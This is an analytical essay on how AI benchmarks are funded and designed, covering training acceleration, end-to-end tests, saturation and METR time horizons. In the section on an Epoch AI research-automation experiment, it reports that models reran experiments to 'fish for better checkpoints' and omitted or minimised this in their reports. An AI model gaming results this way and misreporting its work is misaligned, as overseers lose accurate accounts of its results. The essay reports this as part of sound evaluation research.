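
LedgerTest, the invented bookkeeping benchmark, would have met some of these funders' criteria but not others. In 2023, its twenty tasks would have been enough, but its scoring would have counted against it because a model that finds nine of ten planted errors scores zero, the same as a model that finds none. Anthropic might have liked the automatic scoring and asked for many more folders. In 2025, the benchmark would have failed immediately because bookkeeping has no bearing on catastrophic risks.

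### Where acceleration came in

Open Philanthropy weighed acceleration before it opened the 2023 call, partly through Cotra's survey, and decided to go ahead with the program as a whole. But none of the three Cs is about acceleration, so under the published criteria a benchmark would not be marked down for being excellent training material.

Open Philanthropy's eligibility rules excluded projects whose main purpose was to build better agents, but allowed for researchers improving an agent a little while finding out what it could do. Governments don't always exclude such work. In late 2024, Britain's AISI (now the AI Security Institute) ran a bounty program for new tests and also offered to license software that makes agents perform better, because it wanted to see the full extent of what models could do.

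The exclusion applied to projects, not to people. A critic pointed out that $1,045,620 had gone to Princeton for a software engineering benchmark led by a professor who works on autonomous agents. Another $547,452 had gone to a Carnegie Mellon professor who had co-founded a company that makes an open-source coding agent. Someone replied that a person can do both helpful and harmful work, and that a benchmark makes it unusually easy to see whether the funder got what it paid for. That is a fair answer to the worry about misspent money, but it doesn't address whether the benchmark itself will speed up the development of agents.

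The webinar slides for the call, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, suggest withholding some of the benchmarks as a partial remedy. The presenter personally thought most benchmarks would do more good than harm anyway.

The 2025 criteria don't include acceleration either. Coefficient Giving invited separate work on keeping dangerous abilities from becoming targets, but it did not require applicants proposing a new benchmark to address the problem. The omission matters most for tests of whether AI can do AI research. Coefficient Giving wanted these tests because AI with that ability might make progress too fast for society to adapt. It also noted that developers have strong economic incentives to improve this ability, which is a reason to expect them to use the tests.

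Another part of the 2025 call invited studies of how much models gain from better prompts, extra tools and additional training. Applicants didn't have to discuss acceleration, but one reader worried that such studies could help developers, and suggested tracing the gains on an old model instead. A member of the funder's staff replied that outsiders probably wouldn't speed up AI development much, but could imagine good reasons to keep the methods private.

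### The side effects of each criterion

Funders chose these properties to make tests more informative, but many of them also change how useful a test is to developers. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five things that make a task easy to train on. People agree on what a good solution is, a grader can check a solution in seconds, it can check many at once, its judgments closely match the quality of the work, and it can rank many solutions to the same problem. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, adds that a model must be able to restart the task as often as necessary (quoted in Willison, 2025).

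Partial credit makes ranking possible, and it helps most on hard tasks. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of balancing a LedgerTest folder. In a batch of sixteen attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^16, or 1.6%. The other 98.4% of batches contain sixteen zeros, so the training algorithm cannot rank the attempts. If the scoring program also gives a point for each planted error found, some attempts will usually score higher than others, and the model can start to learn. Partial credit matters much less once the model succeeds a quarter of the time, because only about 1% of batches fail completely. Wei notes that averaging many right-or-wrong results also produces a continuous score.

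Feedback during a task has a similar effect. It may make a test more realistic, since professionals get feedback too, but an automatic grader that can give a model feedback partway through a task can also be used to reward it at that point. Shared testing software probably matters less. It saves every user some work, including developers, but the largest companies have plenty of engineers to do that work anyway.

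The properties that Open Philanthropy was willing to give up in 2023 would all have made training on the tasks easier. If a task costs $500 to run and takes a person an hour to judge, testing a model once on twenty such tasks costs $10,000 and takes twenty hours of judging. Training on 1,000 of them, with sixteen attempts at each and ten passes through the set, takes 160,000 attempts, which cost $80 million and need about 80 working years of judging. A rich developer could afford that, but the same money would buy far more training on tasks that a program can grade.

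Human-judged tasks are harder to train models on, but this protection was an accident. Open Philanthropy accepted more expensive tests to make them more valid. The protection may not last. In 2024 Anthropic also wanted to fund large collections of answers with correct scores and marking rules, so that models could learn to judge other models' work reliably. Once a model can judge as well as a person, human-judged tasks lose much of this protection.

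Construct validity, the property funders value most, also makes a test a better target for developers to train on. If LedgerTest has a loophole, a developer who trains on it may end up with a model that is good at the loophole and no better at bookkeeping, whereas every point gained on a perfectly valid test is real skill. Schmidt Sciences wants tests that stay valid when developers train for them, and these would have the same problem. Funders shouldn't pay for invalid tests, which would misinform everybody, but validity can't count as a safeguard against acceleration.

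Some properties of a test matter more to investors than to engineers. Nobody could train a model efficiently on Suleyman's million-dollar test, because each attempt might take months, but few other results would attract as much investment as a pass. Human comparison scores mostly don't help developers train models, but they do lead to headlines such as "AI has overtaken bookkeepers".

| Property | Effect on training | Effect on investment |
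|---|---|---|
| Automatic scoring, many tasks, exact reproducibility | Helps a lot | Small |
| A large open dataset with a commercial plan | Helps a lot | Helps |
| Partial credit, a range from easy to hard, feedback | Helps, mostly on hard tasks | Small |
| Shared software, full documentation | Helps a little | Small |
| High cost, human judges, few tasks | Hinders | Small |
| Tasks kept private or out of training data | Hinders a little | None if scores are public |
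| Construct validity, predictive validity, validity under training | Makes training more worthwhile | Makes good scores more convincing |
| Great difficulty, consequential tasks | Hinders until models sometimes succeed | Helps once they do |
| Human scores for comparison | Small | Helps |
| A specific dangerous ability | Less commercial reason to train, except for AI research and some hacking | Varies with the ability |
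| Simple design, expert review, small trials | Small | Small |

Coefficient Giving's 2025 preference for tests of specific dangers probably reduces acceleration, while three of its four bonuses make training somewhat easier. These judgments are rough, but they show why a single label like "rigorous" or "realistic" isn't enough to decide whether a test is safe to fund.

### Cotra's verdict on the program

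In an interview published in 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Cotra said she was "pretty happy" with how the $25 million benchmark program had turned out. She had mostly advised applicants to make their tasks far more realistic and difficult, and to assume that they were still too easy. She conceded that a critic of such detailed work could say she might have funded twice as much, across ten areas, with much less effort.

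The companion call, for evidence other than benchmarks, drew much less interest and led to only $2 million to $3 million in grants. Cotra said this was because other good measurements are harder to think of, even though everyone agrees that benchmarks overestimate how well AI does in the messier real world. She was most excited by the call's LEAP project, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of AI experts, economists and skilled forecasters for detailed predictions and later checks who was right.

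She had become doubtful that benchmarks alone would lead anyone to warn of danger. Each time developers' scores climb until a test saturates, researchers build a harder one. A perfect score on every benchmark then available would not have convinced her that an AI could take over the world, so the tests were still far from providing the decisive evidence sought in the 2023 call. She thought the clearest sign would be a company noticing that its researchers were making discoveries faster than before, though by then it would be very late.

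## Measuring whole consequential outcomes instead of trainable component skills

Cotra thought the clearest sign of danger would be a company's researchers making discoveries faster, which is a real-world outcome. Most benchmarks measure something much smaller. A component-skill test measures one separable skill and is usually short, cheap and scored automatically. To pass an end-to-end task, a system must achieve a whole consequential outcome, using whatever skills that takes.

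OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which an AI agent interprets raw experimental data. Biologists need this component skill, but an AI could have it and still be of little use to a beginner whose cells keep dying. Researchers can measure the outcome itself by giving beginners a laboratory experiment and an AI model for two months, then counting how many get the experiment to work.

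Barnes told Filan that her group tries to connect dangerous outcomes to simple tests. The evaluators start with a story of how something very bad might happen and list what an AI would have to do in it. They turn the list into a task that is their best stand-in for the danger, though it might take weeks and use tens of thousands of dollars of computing. Then they look for shorter, cheaper tasks that predict the result of the full task, ideally ending with simple questions, such as whether a model can recognize the right next step.

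She doesn't begin with the simple questions because it is hard to know which skill is limiting a model. Exams can also mean something different for a model than for a person. Someone who passes medical exams will probably make a decent doctor, but the same marks are a much worse guide to how well a model would do the job.

| | Component-skill test | End-to-end task |
|---|---|---|
| Length of an attempt | Minutes, sometimes hours | Days to months |
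| Cost of an attempt | Cents to a few dollars | Often thousands of dollars |
| Scoring | A program | The real result, or experts |
| Similar items | Hundreds or thousands | Few, sometimes one |
| Link to a real outcome | Readers have to infer it | Direct, or nearly so |

These properties usually go together, but the difficult cases for a funder are tests in which they come apart.

### How a set of tests becomes a training environment

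SWE-bench is a well-known benchmark of software repairs. Each task consists of a bug report from a public software project, the code before the bug was fixed, and the tests that confirm the fix. A model gets the report and the code, and it succeeds if its repaired code passes the tests.

To turn this into a training environment, engineers put the code on a virtual computer that they can reset after every attempt. They let a model read the files and run programs there, and use the test results as the reward. Then they collect thousands more bugs from other public projects, so that the model learns to repair software instead of memorizing a few repairs.

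In 2024 Jiayi Pan and colleagues released SWE-Gym, a set of 2,438 such tasks. Training on successful attempts at them raised a model's success rate on versions of SWE-bench by up to 19 percentage points. In 2025 some of SWE-bench's creators released SWE-smith, software that plants new bugs in working code, and used it to make 50,000 tasks. As in the LedgerTest example, neither group needed the benchmark's own items.

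Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives Claude Mythos Preview's score on SWE-bench as 93.9%, about as high as a benchmark with some faulty items allows. AI companies rarely publish what they train on, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came from environments like these. But the companies clearly want them, since The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year.

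By 2026, people were building environments from much bigger jobs. OpenRSI, a research community that lists several American universities and IBM as partners, uses well-known projects in which people developed AI models. Its agents try to improve on the human recipe, and a fixed program scores their attempts. One run uses 5,815 to 20,864 hours on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, and costs roughly $12,000 to $42,000 at $2 an hour.

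### The argument for whole outcomes

The argument for end-to-end tests is that a completed outcome is more convincing than a score on exercises, harder to train on, and closer to the harm people fear. A funder gets more information with less acceleration if all three claims are true and developers don't already want the outcome for its own sake.

Benchmark scores can mislead. In November 2026, Kelly Hong gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them topped Epoch's own index of benchmark results. The test covers only one small employer with unusual work, but a manager would learn more from it than from the index.

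### Making a million dollars

Mustafa Suleyman proposed an end-to-end test that Open Philanthropy cited as an example of a consequential task. According to ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, the whole instruction is to make $1 million on an online retail platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. Fortune (2023) reported that the AI has to think of an original product, write a business plan, find manufacturers and list the item for sale.

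Hackaday, a website for electronics hobbyists, objected that most people would fail this test too, and that a spreadsheet picking mutual funds could pass it given enough time. The time limit rules out the spreadsheet, since $100,000 growing at 7% a year takes 34 years to reach $1 million. Luck is a bigger problem, because an agent that staked everything on a fair bet paying ten times the stake would pass one time in ten. A single success among many attempts would therefore prove little. Three successes in three attempts would be convincing, but making those attempts would put $300,000 at risk.

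In January 2026 Suleyman, by then head of AI at Microsoft, restated the test to require that the agent make the money legally (Agarwal 2026, *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*). This rules out fraud, an obvious shortcut, but fraud is also one of the results that someone worried about dangerous AI would most want to know about.

Running a real shop is far too slow for training, but a developer could simulate a shop and its customers, run the simulation in minutes and use the final bank balance as the reward. What a model learned there about pricing and suppliers might help it run a real one.

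The developer would have a strong reason to try, because many people would buy a system that could pass the test. Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* quotes a news report that presented the test as a target, calling it "a new north star for researchers". A pass would provide a lot of information about AI's economic impact, but a funder worried about acceleration should probably leave the test for Microsoft to fund.

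### A complete cyberattack

Fewer customers want an AI that can break into networks. In 2025 Coefficient Giving asked for hacking tests that cover the entire "kill chain", the steps from choosing a target to doing the damage. It also wanted scores compared with what particular kinds of attacker can do.

Testing the steps of an attack separately can badly misstate the chance that the whole attack works. Suppose an attack has ten steps, the model gets one try at each, and its success on each step is independent of the others.

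| Success on each step alone | Success on the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model that scores 90% on the exercises would therefore fail at the attack about two times in three. In a real attack, an agent can improve its chances by retrying failed steps, though defenders may notice the failures. A simulation of the whole attack can include both retries and defenders. It also requires the agent to work out what to do next, which separate exercises usually specify.

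The whole-attack score can also make a model look too safe. If a criminal can do nine of an attack's ten steps and the model can do the other, the model will score zero on its own, even though the criminal could complete the attack with its help. A test of the difficult step is better for detecting that kind of danger.

Simulated attacks are fairly easy to train on. Engineers can reset a virtual network after each attempt, check automatically whether the agent reached a certain file, and generate thousands of slightly different networks. The main protection against developers training on these tests is that ordinary customers don't pay for attacks, though they will pay for an AI that finds security holes in their own systems. Restricting access to the tests can help, but the public then learns less from them.

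### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether models can do a whole piece of AI research. The researchers chose a recent paper that had introduced SDPO, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper, a strong existing method to improve on. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet connection. The models had to come up with an idea, program it, run experiments and decide what to try next.

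On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but its method made training much slower. When the researchers compared results at similar running times and left out gains from rerunning experiments, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable's technique didn't improve performance.

Both models reran nearly identical experiments until random variation made a useless method look better. In its working notes, Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved model versions that happened to score well. Fable's report mentioned these reruns only in passing, and Sol's report omitted its own.

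This is a good argument for measuring the whole job. Both models could write code and run experiments, so a test of those skills alone might not have shown that they lacked a useful idea or that their results were inflated. But the researchers found the inflation only by reading the models' work, so much of the information came from human checking. They also had just one paper to compare with, and the two models' failure to match one technique is weak evidence of how they would do on others.

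The single task also went out of date quickly. While Epoch AI was finishing its report, companies released newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra did best, after searching the code it was given for "SDPO". Neither it nor Fable 5.1 fully solved the task, which suggests that carrying out an idea was still difficult even for models that knew it.

A developer could easily make more tasks of this kind from almost any new paper that reports a measured improvement. At $2 per chip-hour, each attempt costs about $6,000. Training on 1,000 papers with sixteen attempts at each would cost $96 million, a large sum but one a leading company could afford. If the reward were the raw score, the training would partly teach models to seek lucky results, so the developer would first need a reliable way to detect this.

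Epoch AI's single, hand-checked task probably does little to speed up AI development. But Owen and Bye plan to expand and repeat the method, and a version with hundreds of papers and reliable automatic checks would be very useful to a company building an automated researcher.

### Trials with people

The purest way to measure outcomes is to measure what people accomplish with AI. In a randomized trial, researchers randomly choose who may use it, so a large enough difference between the groups is probably due to the AI.

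*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, which METR ran between February and June 2025. METR paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to work on public software projects they already contributed to and had known for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real jobs and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each job. Listing the jobs first matters because AI can make people write longer programs or split their work into more pieces, which looks like extra output if researchers count lines or pieces.

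The study compared the average time programmers took to finish jobs with and without AI. The programmers expected to take 24% less time with AI, while experts in economics and machine learning predicted reductions of 39% and 38%. The jobs actually took 19% longer with AI, yet the programmers still believed afterwards that it had saved them 20%. The estimate was rough because only 16 people took part, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, and it applies to experts working on code they knew extremely well. The result is still a useful warning against inferring productivity from benchmark scores or users' own impressions.

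When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, a fair comparison was harder to get, because people become less willing to work without a technology as it becomes more useful. The change in time taken was −18% for ten of the original programmers and −4% for 47 new ones, and both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they might have to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back jobs that they didn't want to do without it. Lower pay, now $50 an hour, probably made this worse.

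METR has since tried to avoid this problem. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it gave participants eight hours to make the same training program run faster and randomly assigned each of them an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to do as well as people with the older Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This pilot compares one model with another, so it can't show how much either helps compared with using no AI.

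*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to do tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants got safety training but no protocols, and had to work out for themselves which materials to request.

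Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people in the internet group, who did not have AI (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. So few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction, and the confidence interval ran from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. But at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of people succeeded with AI than without it.

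In on-screen tests, by contrast, AI raised beginners' accuracy on sets of biology problems from about 5% to over 17% (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). Anyone who knew only that result might have expected AI to help greatly in the laboratory too.

A later look at the trial's records weakens the conclusion that the need for hands-on skill protects us from amateurs with chatbots. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task, choosing and joining pieces of DNA. The original trial had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right pieces, of whom 12 completed the task. Many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 had tried a combination and method that could work, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high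 as 41% instead of 21%.

The models had often given bad advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The reassuring result therefore depended partly on models that were already out of date, which researchers could learn only by looking at a component skill, not from the final count.

### What whole-outcome tests cost

Trials with human participants are expensive. The programmers in METR's first trial worked about 490 hours and earned roughly $74,000, which doesn't include the cost of analyzing the results. The laboratory trial had 39 four-hour sessions, so it would have taken nearly 24,000 hours in total if every participant had attended all of them.

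Tests of AI agents alone are cheaper but often provide very few data points. METR (2026) had 10 business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and used five tasks. Long tasks also give erratic results, because an agent makes so many choices that two attempts at the same task can end very differently (Girit, Shor and colleagues, *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, 2026). If an agent completes a simulated attack in three out of ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60%.

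Scores of zero are particularly hard to interpret. Barnes recalls an Anthropic engineer who got no points on one of METR's tasks because they spent all their time on an ambitious approach that didn't work. An agent could score zero for the same reason, or because a fault in the setup makes the task impossible.

The warning can also come late. In the ten-step attack, a model's success rate on each step may rise from 50% to 70% while its chance of completing the whole attack stays below 3%. Ten attempts at each level would probably all fail, so a government relying on them would see no change. The model would then need to improve only to 90% on each step for the whole attack to succeed about a third of the time.

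An end-to-end score doesn't show how much of a failed task an agent completed, so the usual remedy is to score subtasks. In an early METR test, an agent built on GPT-4 tried to trick a volunteer into giving up a password. It researched the person and wrote a reasonable email, but its fake web page was unconvincing, and an end-to-end score would record only the failure. Open Philanthropy suggested having experts rate from 0 to 100 how close an agent came, or starting the agent from a half-finished job to see whether it could do the rest. Like other partial credit, such scores can also help developers train models if they are assigned automatically.

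### Whether long tasks are still hard to train on

Length alone used to make tasks somewhat harder to train on, since an agent that works for hours before anyone scores it provides few rewards to learn from. Developers can now handle this better. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compares two training methods across more than 1,200 runs, some with agents rewarded only at the end of long tasks. One method uses a "critic", a second network that learns to predict partway through how well an attempt will turn out. The other has no critic and compares the final results of several attempts. The critic helped most when computing power was limited. On longer and more complex tasks, the method without a critic needed larger batches to catch up. Developers can therefore train on long tasks, but doing so takes more computing power.

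Epoch AI and METR's MirrorCode benchmark has tasks that are long and easy to score. An agent gets the instructions for an existing program and a copy that it can run but not read, and must write a new program that behaves exactly the same way. Tom Adamczewski, who developed the benchmark, guesses that the hardest task models could definitely complete would take an unaided engineer several weeks. Thousands of existing programs could supply further tasks. Adamczewski meant the benchmark to be very hard, but models could do many of the early tasks before he released it. He thinks exact specifications help the models because an agent can track its progress.

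Scores are also rising quickly on tasks closer to AI research. On PostTrainBench, where agents try to improve another AI model by further training, the best score in one line of models rose from 9.9% to 23.2% in about six months, according to Import AI's *LLMs training other LLMs* (2026). This increase doesn't prove that developers trained on similar tasks. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* found that agents lacked creativity and judgment, but leaves open how quickly more targeted training could fix this.

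A funder can therefore learn more from the cost of many attempts than from the length of a single attempt. The figures below assume $2 per chip-hour and, for the invented bookkeeping test, $5 per attempt.

| Test | One attempt | 10,000 attempts | How success is decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| LedgerTest | $5 | $50,000 | A program |
| Epoch AI's research task | $6,000 | $60 million | A program, then people checking for inflated results |
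| OpenRSI's largest sample task | $42,000 | $420 million | A program |
| Suleyman's test | $100,000 at stake for months | $1 billion at stake | The money made |
| The laboratory trial | Up to 156 hours of a beginner's time | 1.6 million hours | Judges who don't know who had AI |

A task that a computer can reset and a program can score offers little resistance to training, however long the task takes. The remaining obstacle is price, which keeps out universities and small companies more than the leading developers. Tests that depend on real customers, living cells or human volunteers are still very hard to train on directly. Good simulations would make training easier, and they will probably come much sooner for online shops than for laboratories.

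## Preferring tests that take long to saturate

End-to-end tests can cost millions of dollars to build, so funders want them to stay informative for years. In 2025, Coefficient Giving asked for benchmarks "difficult enough to resist saturation". Difficulty is only one factor in how long a test lasts, and a test that lasts longer also gives developers more time to optimize for it.

### Deciding when a test is saturated

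Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart and are near the highest score achievable in practice. If the scores are close together but not near that limit, the benchmark has stagnated, and a better model may still score clearly higher than the rest. The definition doesn't depend on whether models beat human experts, since models that do can still differ from each other.

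The saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's standard error. The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error.

Suppose LedgerTest had 1,000 tasks and the top five scores ranged from 93% to 95%. The gap's standard error would be 1.1 points, *R* would be 1.9 and the index would be 0.03, so the test would look far from saturated. But Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of tasks, so that a few very large benchmarks don't distort the comparison. They would treat the 1,000 tasks as about 32, which raises the standard error to 6 points and the index to 0.89.

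Of the 60 text benchmarks they studied, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which they class as high saturation. That count depends heavily on the formula's use of the square root of the number of tasks. When they used the full number instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, out of five, though the ranking of the benchmarks changed little. The formula also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which five models all scored around 40% would count as saturated too.

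The comparisons between benchmarks are more reliable than the count. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but this difference could be due to chance. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Keeping the test items private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks kept them private. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of the formula, since more tasks mean a smaller standard error.

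### Difficulty, range and ceilings

Funders who want a test to last often ask for a hard one, where today's models fail most of the tasks. A test with a wide range of difficulty has tasks that separate weak models and others that separate very strong ones. A test can also be scored on a scale without a ceiling, such as the money a shop earns or how many times faster a program runs.

A simple model shows how these affect a test's useful life. Let *h* be the length of task that an AI completes on half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Suppose the AI's chance of completing a task of length *t* is *h*/(*h* + *t*), which is a logistic curve when task length is plotted on a logarithmic scale. An AI with an *h* of four hours then has a 50% chance at a four-hour task, 67% at a two-hour task and 33% at an eight-hour task. Suppose also that a test is useful while the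 best score is between 10% and 90%.

If every task takes four hours, the score reaches 10% when *h* is 27 minutes and 90% when *h* is 36 hours. To go from one to the other, *h* must grow 81-fold, or double 6.3 times. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that *h* doubled a little less than twice a year on software tasks from 2019 through 2025. At one doubling every 6.5 months, the test would be useful for 41 months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the test would be useful for only 23 months.

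Making every task four times longer delays the start of this period by two doublings, or about seven months at the faster pace, but doesn't lengthen it. Scores stay close to zero until the period starts.

A test with a wider range of task lengths takes longer to saturate. If task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from *a* to *b*, the average score is 1 − ln[(*h* + *b*)/(*h* + *a*)]/ln(*b*/*a*).

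| Task lengths | Doublings from 10% to 90% | Useful life, doubling every 6.5 months | Useful life, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4 hours | 6.3 | 41 months | 23 months |
| 1 to 16 hours | 7.0 | 46 months | 25 months |
| 15 minutes to 64 hours | 8.8 | 57 months | 32 months |
| 4 minutes to 256 hours | 11.2 | 73 months | 40 months |

At the faster pace, even the widest test in the table lasts no longer than the narrowest one did at the slower pace.

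Range matters more when models go abruptly from failing to passing, perhaps because the tasks all depend on one skill. In the example, the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. If the odds fell to a quarter with each doubling instead, the test with only four-hour tasks would last 11 months at the faster pace, and the test with tasks from 15 minutes to 64 hours would last 25 months.

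A test with a wider range of task lengths measures improvement less precisely. When *h* rises from four hours to eight, the score on the four-hour tasks goes from 50% to 67%, but the score on the 15-minute-to-64-hour test reaches only 61%. The wider test therefore needs more than twice as many tasks to detect the same improvement.

Time spent building a test also shortens its useful life. If the best models score 10% on the four-hour tasks when work begins, and building the test takes a year, the best models at release will score 53%.

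### GPQA, FrontierMath and MirrorCode

Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, thinks GPQA shows that a benchmark can stay useful through a change in the technology. Its makers finished it at the end of 2023, before today's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Burnham would date its saturation to the winter of 2025, two years later. By early 2025, o3 had already beaten the human experts by 18 points on GPQA Diamond, the benchmark's hardest set, so a funder who equated saturation with beating experts would have retired it months too soon. Burnham credits the benchmark's expensive preparation. Several experts reviewed each question, and experts tried questions from one another's fields, so the makers knew that physicists found the chemistry questions hard.

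FrontierMath started much lower, with the best models scoring under 2% when it came out. Soon afterwards o3 scored 25%, with the advantages in computing power and access described earlier. By 2026 the host of Epoch AI's podcast described the benchmark as close to saturation after one or two years. Although its problems are far harder than GPQA's, it seems to have taken no longer than GPQA did to get there. Epoch AI has since started a collection of unsolved mathematics problems whose solutions a program can check.

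AI models had solved many of the early tasks in MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs, before Tom Adamczewski could release it. Rein (2026), in *MirrorCode*, announced the preliminary results in April as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take weeks. But no model had solved the whole benchmark when the full version came out. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Every model tested could reliably rebuild the small programs, but none could rebuild any of the largest.

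Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* still has room for improvement partly because of its scoring rule. A rebuilt program must pass every test, and those that fail typically pass at least 90% of them. The main example is gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, a job that Epoch AI thinks would take an unaided engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so they counted as failures. All-or-nothing scoring therefore makes a test last longer partly by hiding progress. If Epoch AI had reported the share of tests passed, *MirrorCode* would have looked nearly saturated on its first day.

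For its regularly updated leaderboard, Epoch AI drops the small programs and keeps 15 medium and large ones. It also gives each attempt up to 10 billion tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. This leaves more room for improvement, but the scores aren't directly comparable with those in the original paper.

### METR's scale in hours

In the example, *h* is what METR calls a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it is estimated. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. An AI agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time, and the time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

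A time horizon measured in hours has no maximum, but any real set of tasks has a longest task. The tasks behind METR's original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR had added some longer tasks by the time it tested Claude Opus 4.6 that month, but its estimate of about 12 hours still had a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, called the suite "nearly saturated". In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. As METR's tasks saturate, the estimated time horizon can keep rising but its confidence interval becomes very wide, whereas scores on an ordinary benchmark bunch together at the top.

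Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. On the new tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues found time horizons of up to 27 hours. That is well below the nearly 70 hours that February's 12 hours would have reached by November if it had doubled every 3.6 months. The February estimate may have been too high, or the new tasks may be harder for their length. In either case, a forecaster can't just put the two sets of results on one trend line.

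Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's 228 earlier tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume that tasks longer than 30 hours will follow the same pattern as shorter ones. METR also had no valid human timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

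Estimates of the pace of improvement are more reliable than estimates of any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the estimated doubling time depends on which tasks METR uses. When METR expanded its suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

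METR also warns against reading a horizon as the amount of a professional's work that AI can take over. Its tasks are tidy, mostly involve software, and need little background knowledge, and the people it times are more like new hires than experienced staff. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80% success with figures for real work inside two AI companies. Estimates based on METR's scale were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, so a scale can stay usable for years and still badly overstate what AI can do in an office.

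Another way around a single test's ceiling is to combine many tests, as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index does. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. But hardly anyone knows what a two-point difference on the index means, whereas a minister can form some idea of a 27-hour task.

### Years of data, and years to aim

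Someone with four years of scores from one test can see whether progress is speeding up. Scores from eight tests that each lasted six months are much harder to combine. But developers also have those four years to train towards the test.

For tasks that a program can score, this conflict is hard to avoid. A task separates models best, and is most useful for training them, when they solve it only some of the time. If a model solves a task 10% or 90% of the time, a batch of sixteen attempts has an 81% chance of containing both successes and failures, which the training algorithm requires. On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which would have been the best training material. A test with a wide range of difficulty takes longer to saturate, but it is also good for training because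 it always has some tasks like these, whatever the model's level.

Burnham argues that even a benchmark that models have saturated by the day of release is "very useful to know" about, because it replaces a vague impression of AI progress with a number. The gotree result supports him, since it would be worth knowing that AI can rebuild a program of that size for $251 even if nobody ever ran MirrorCode again.

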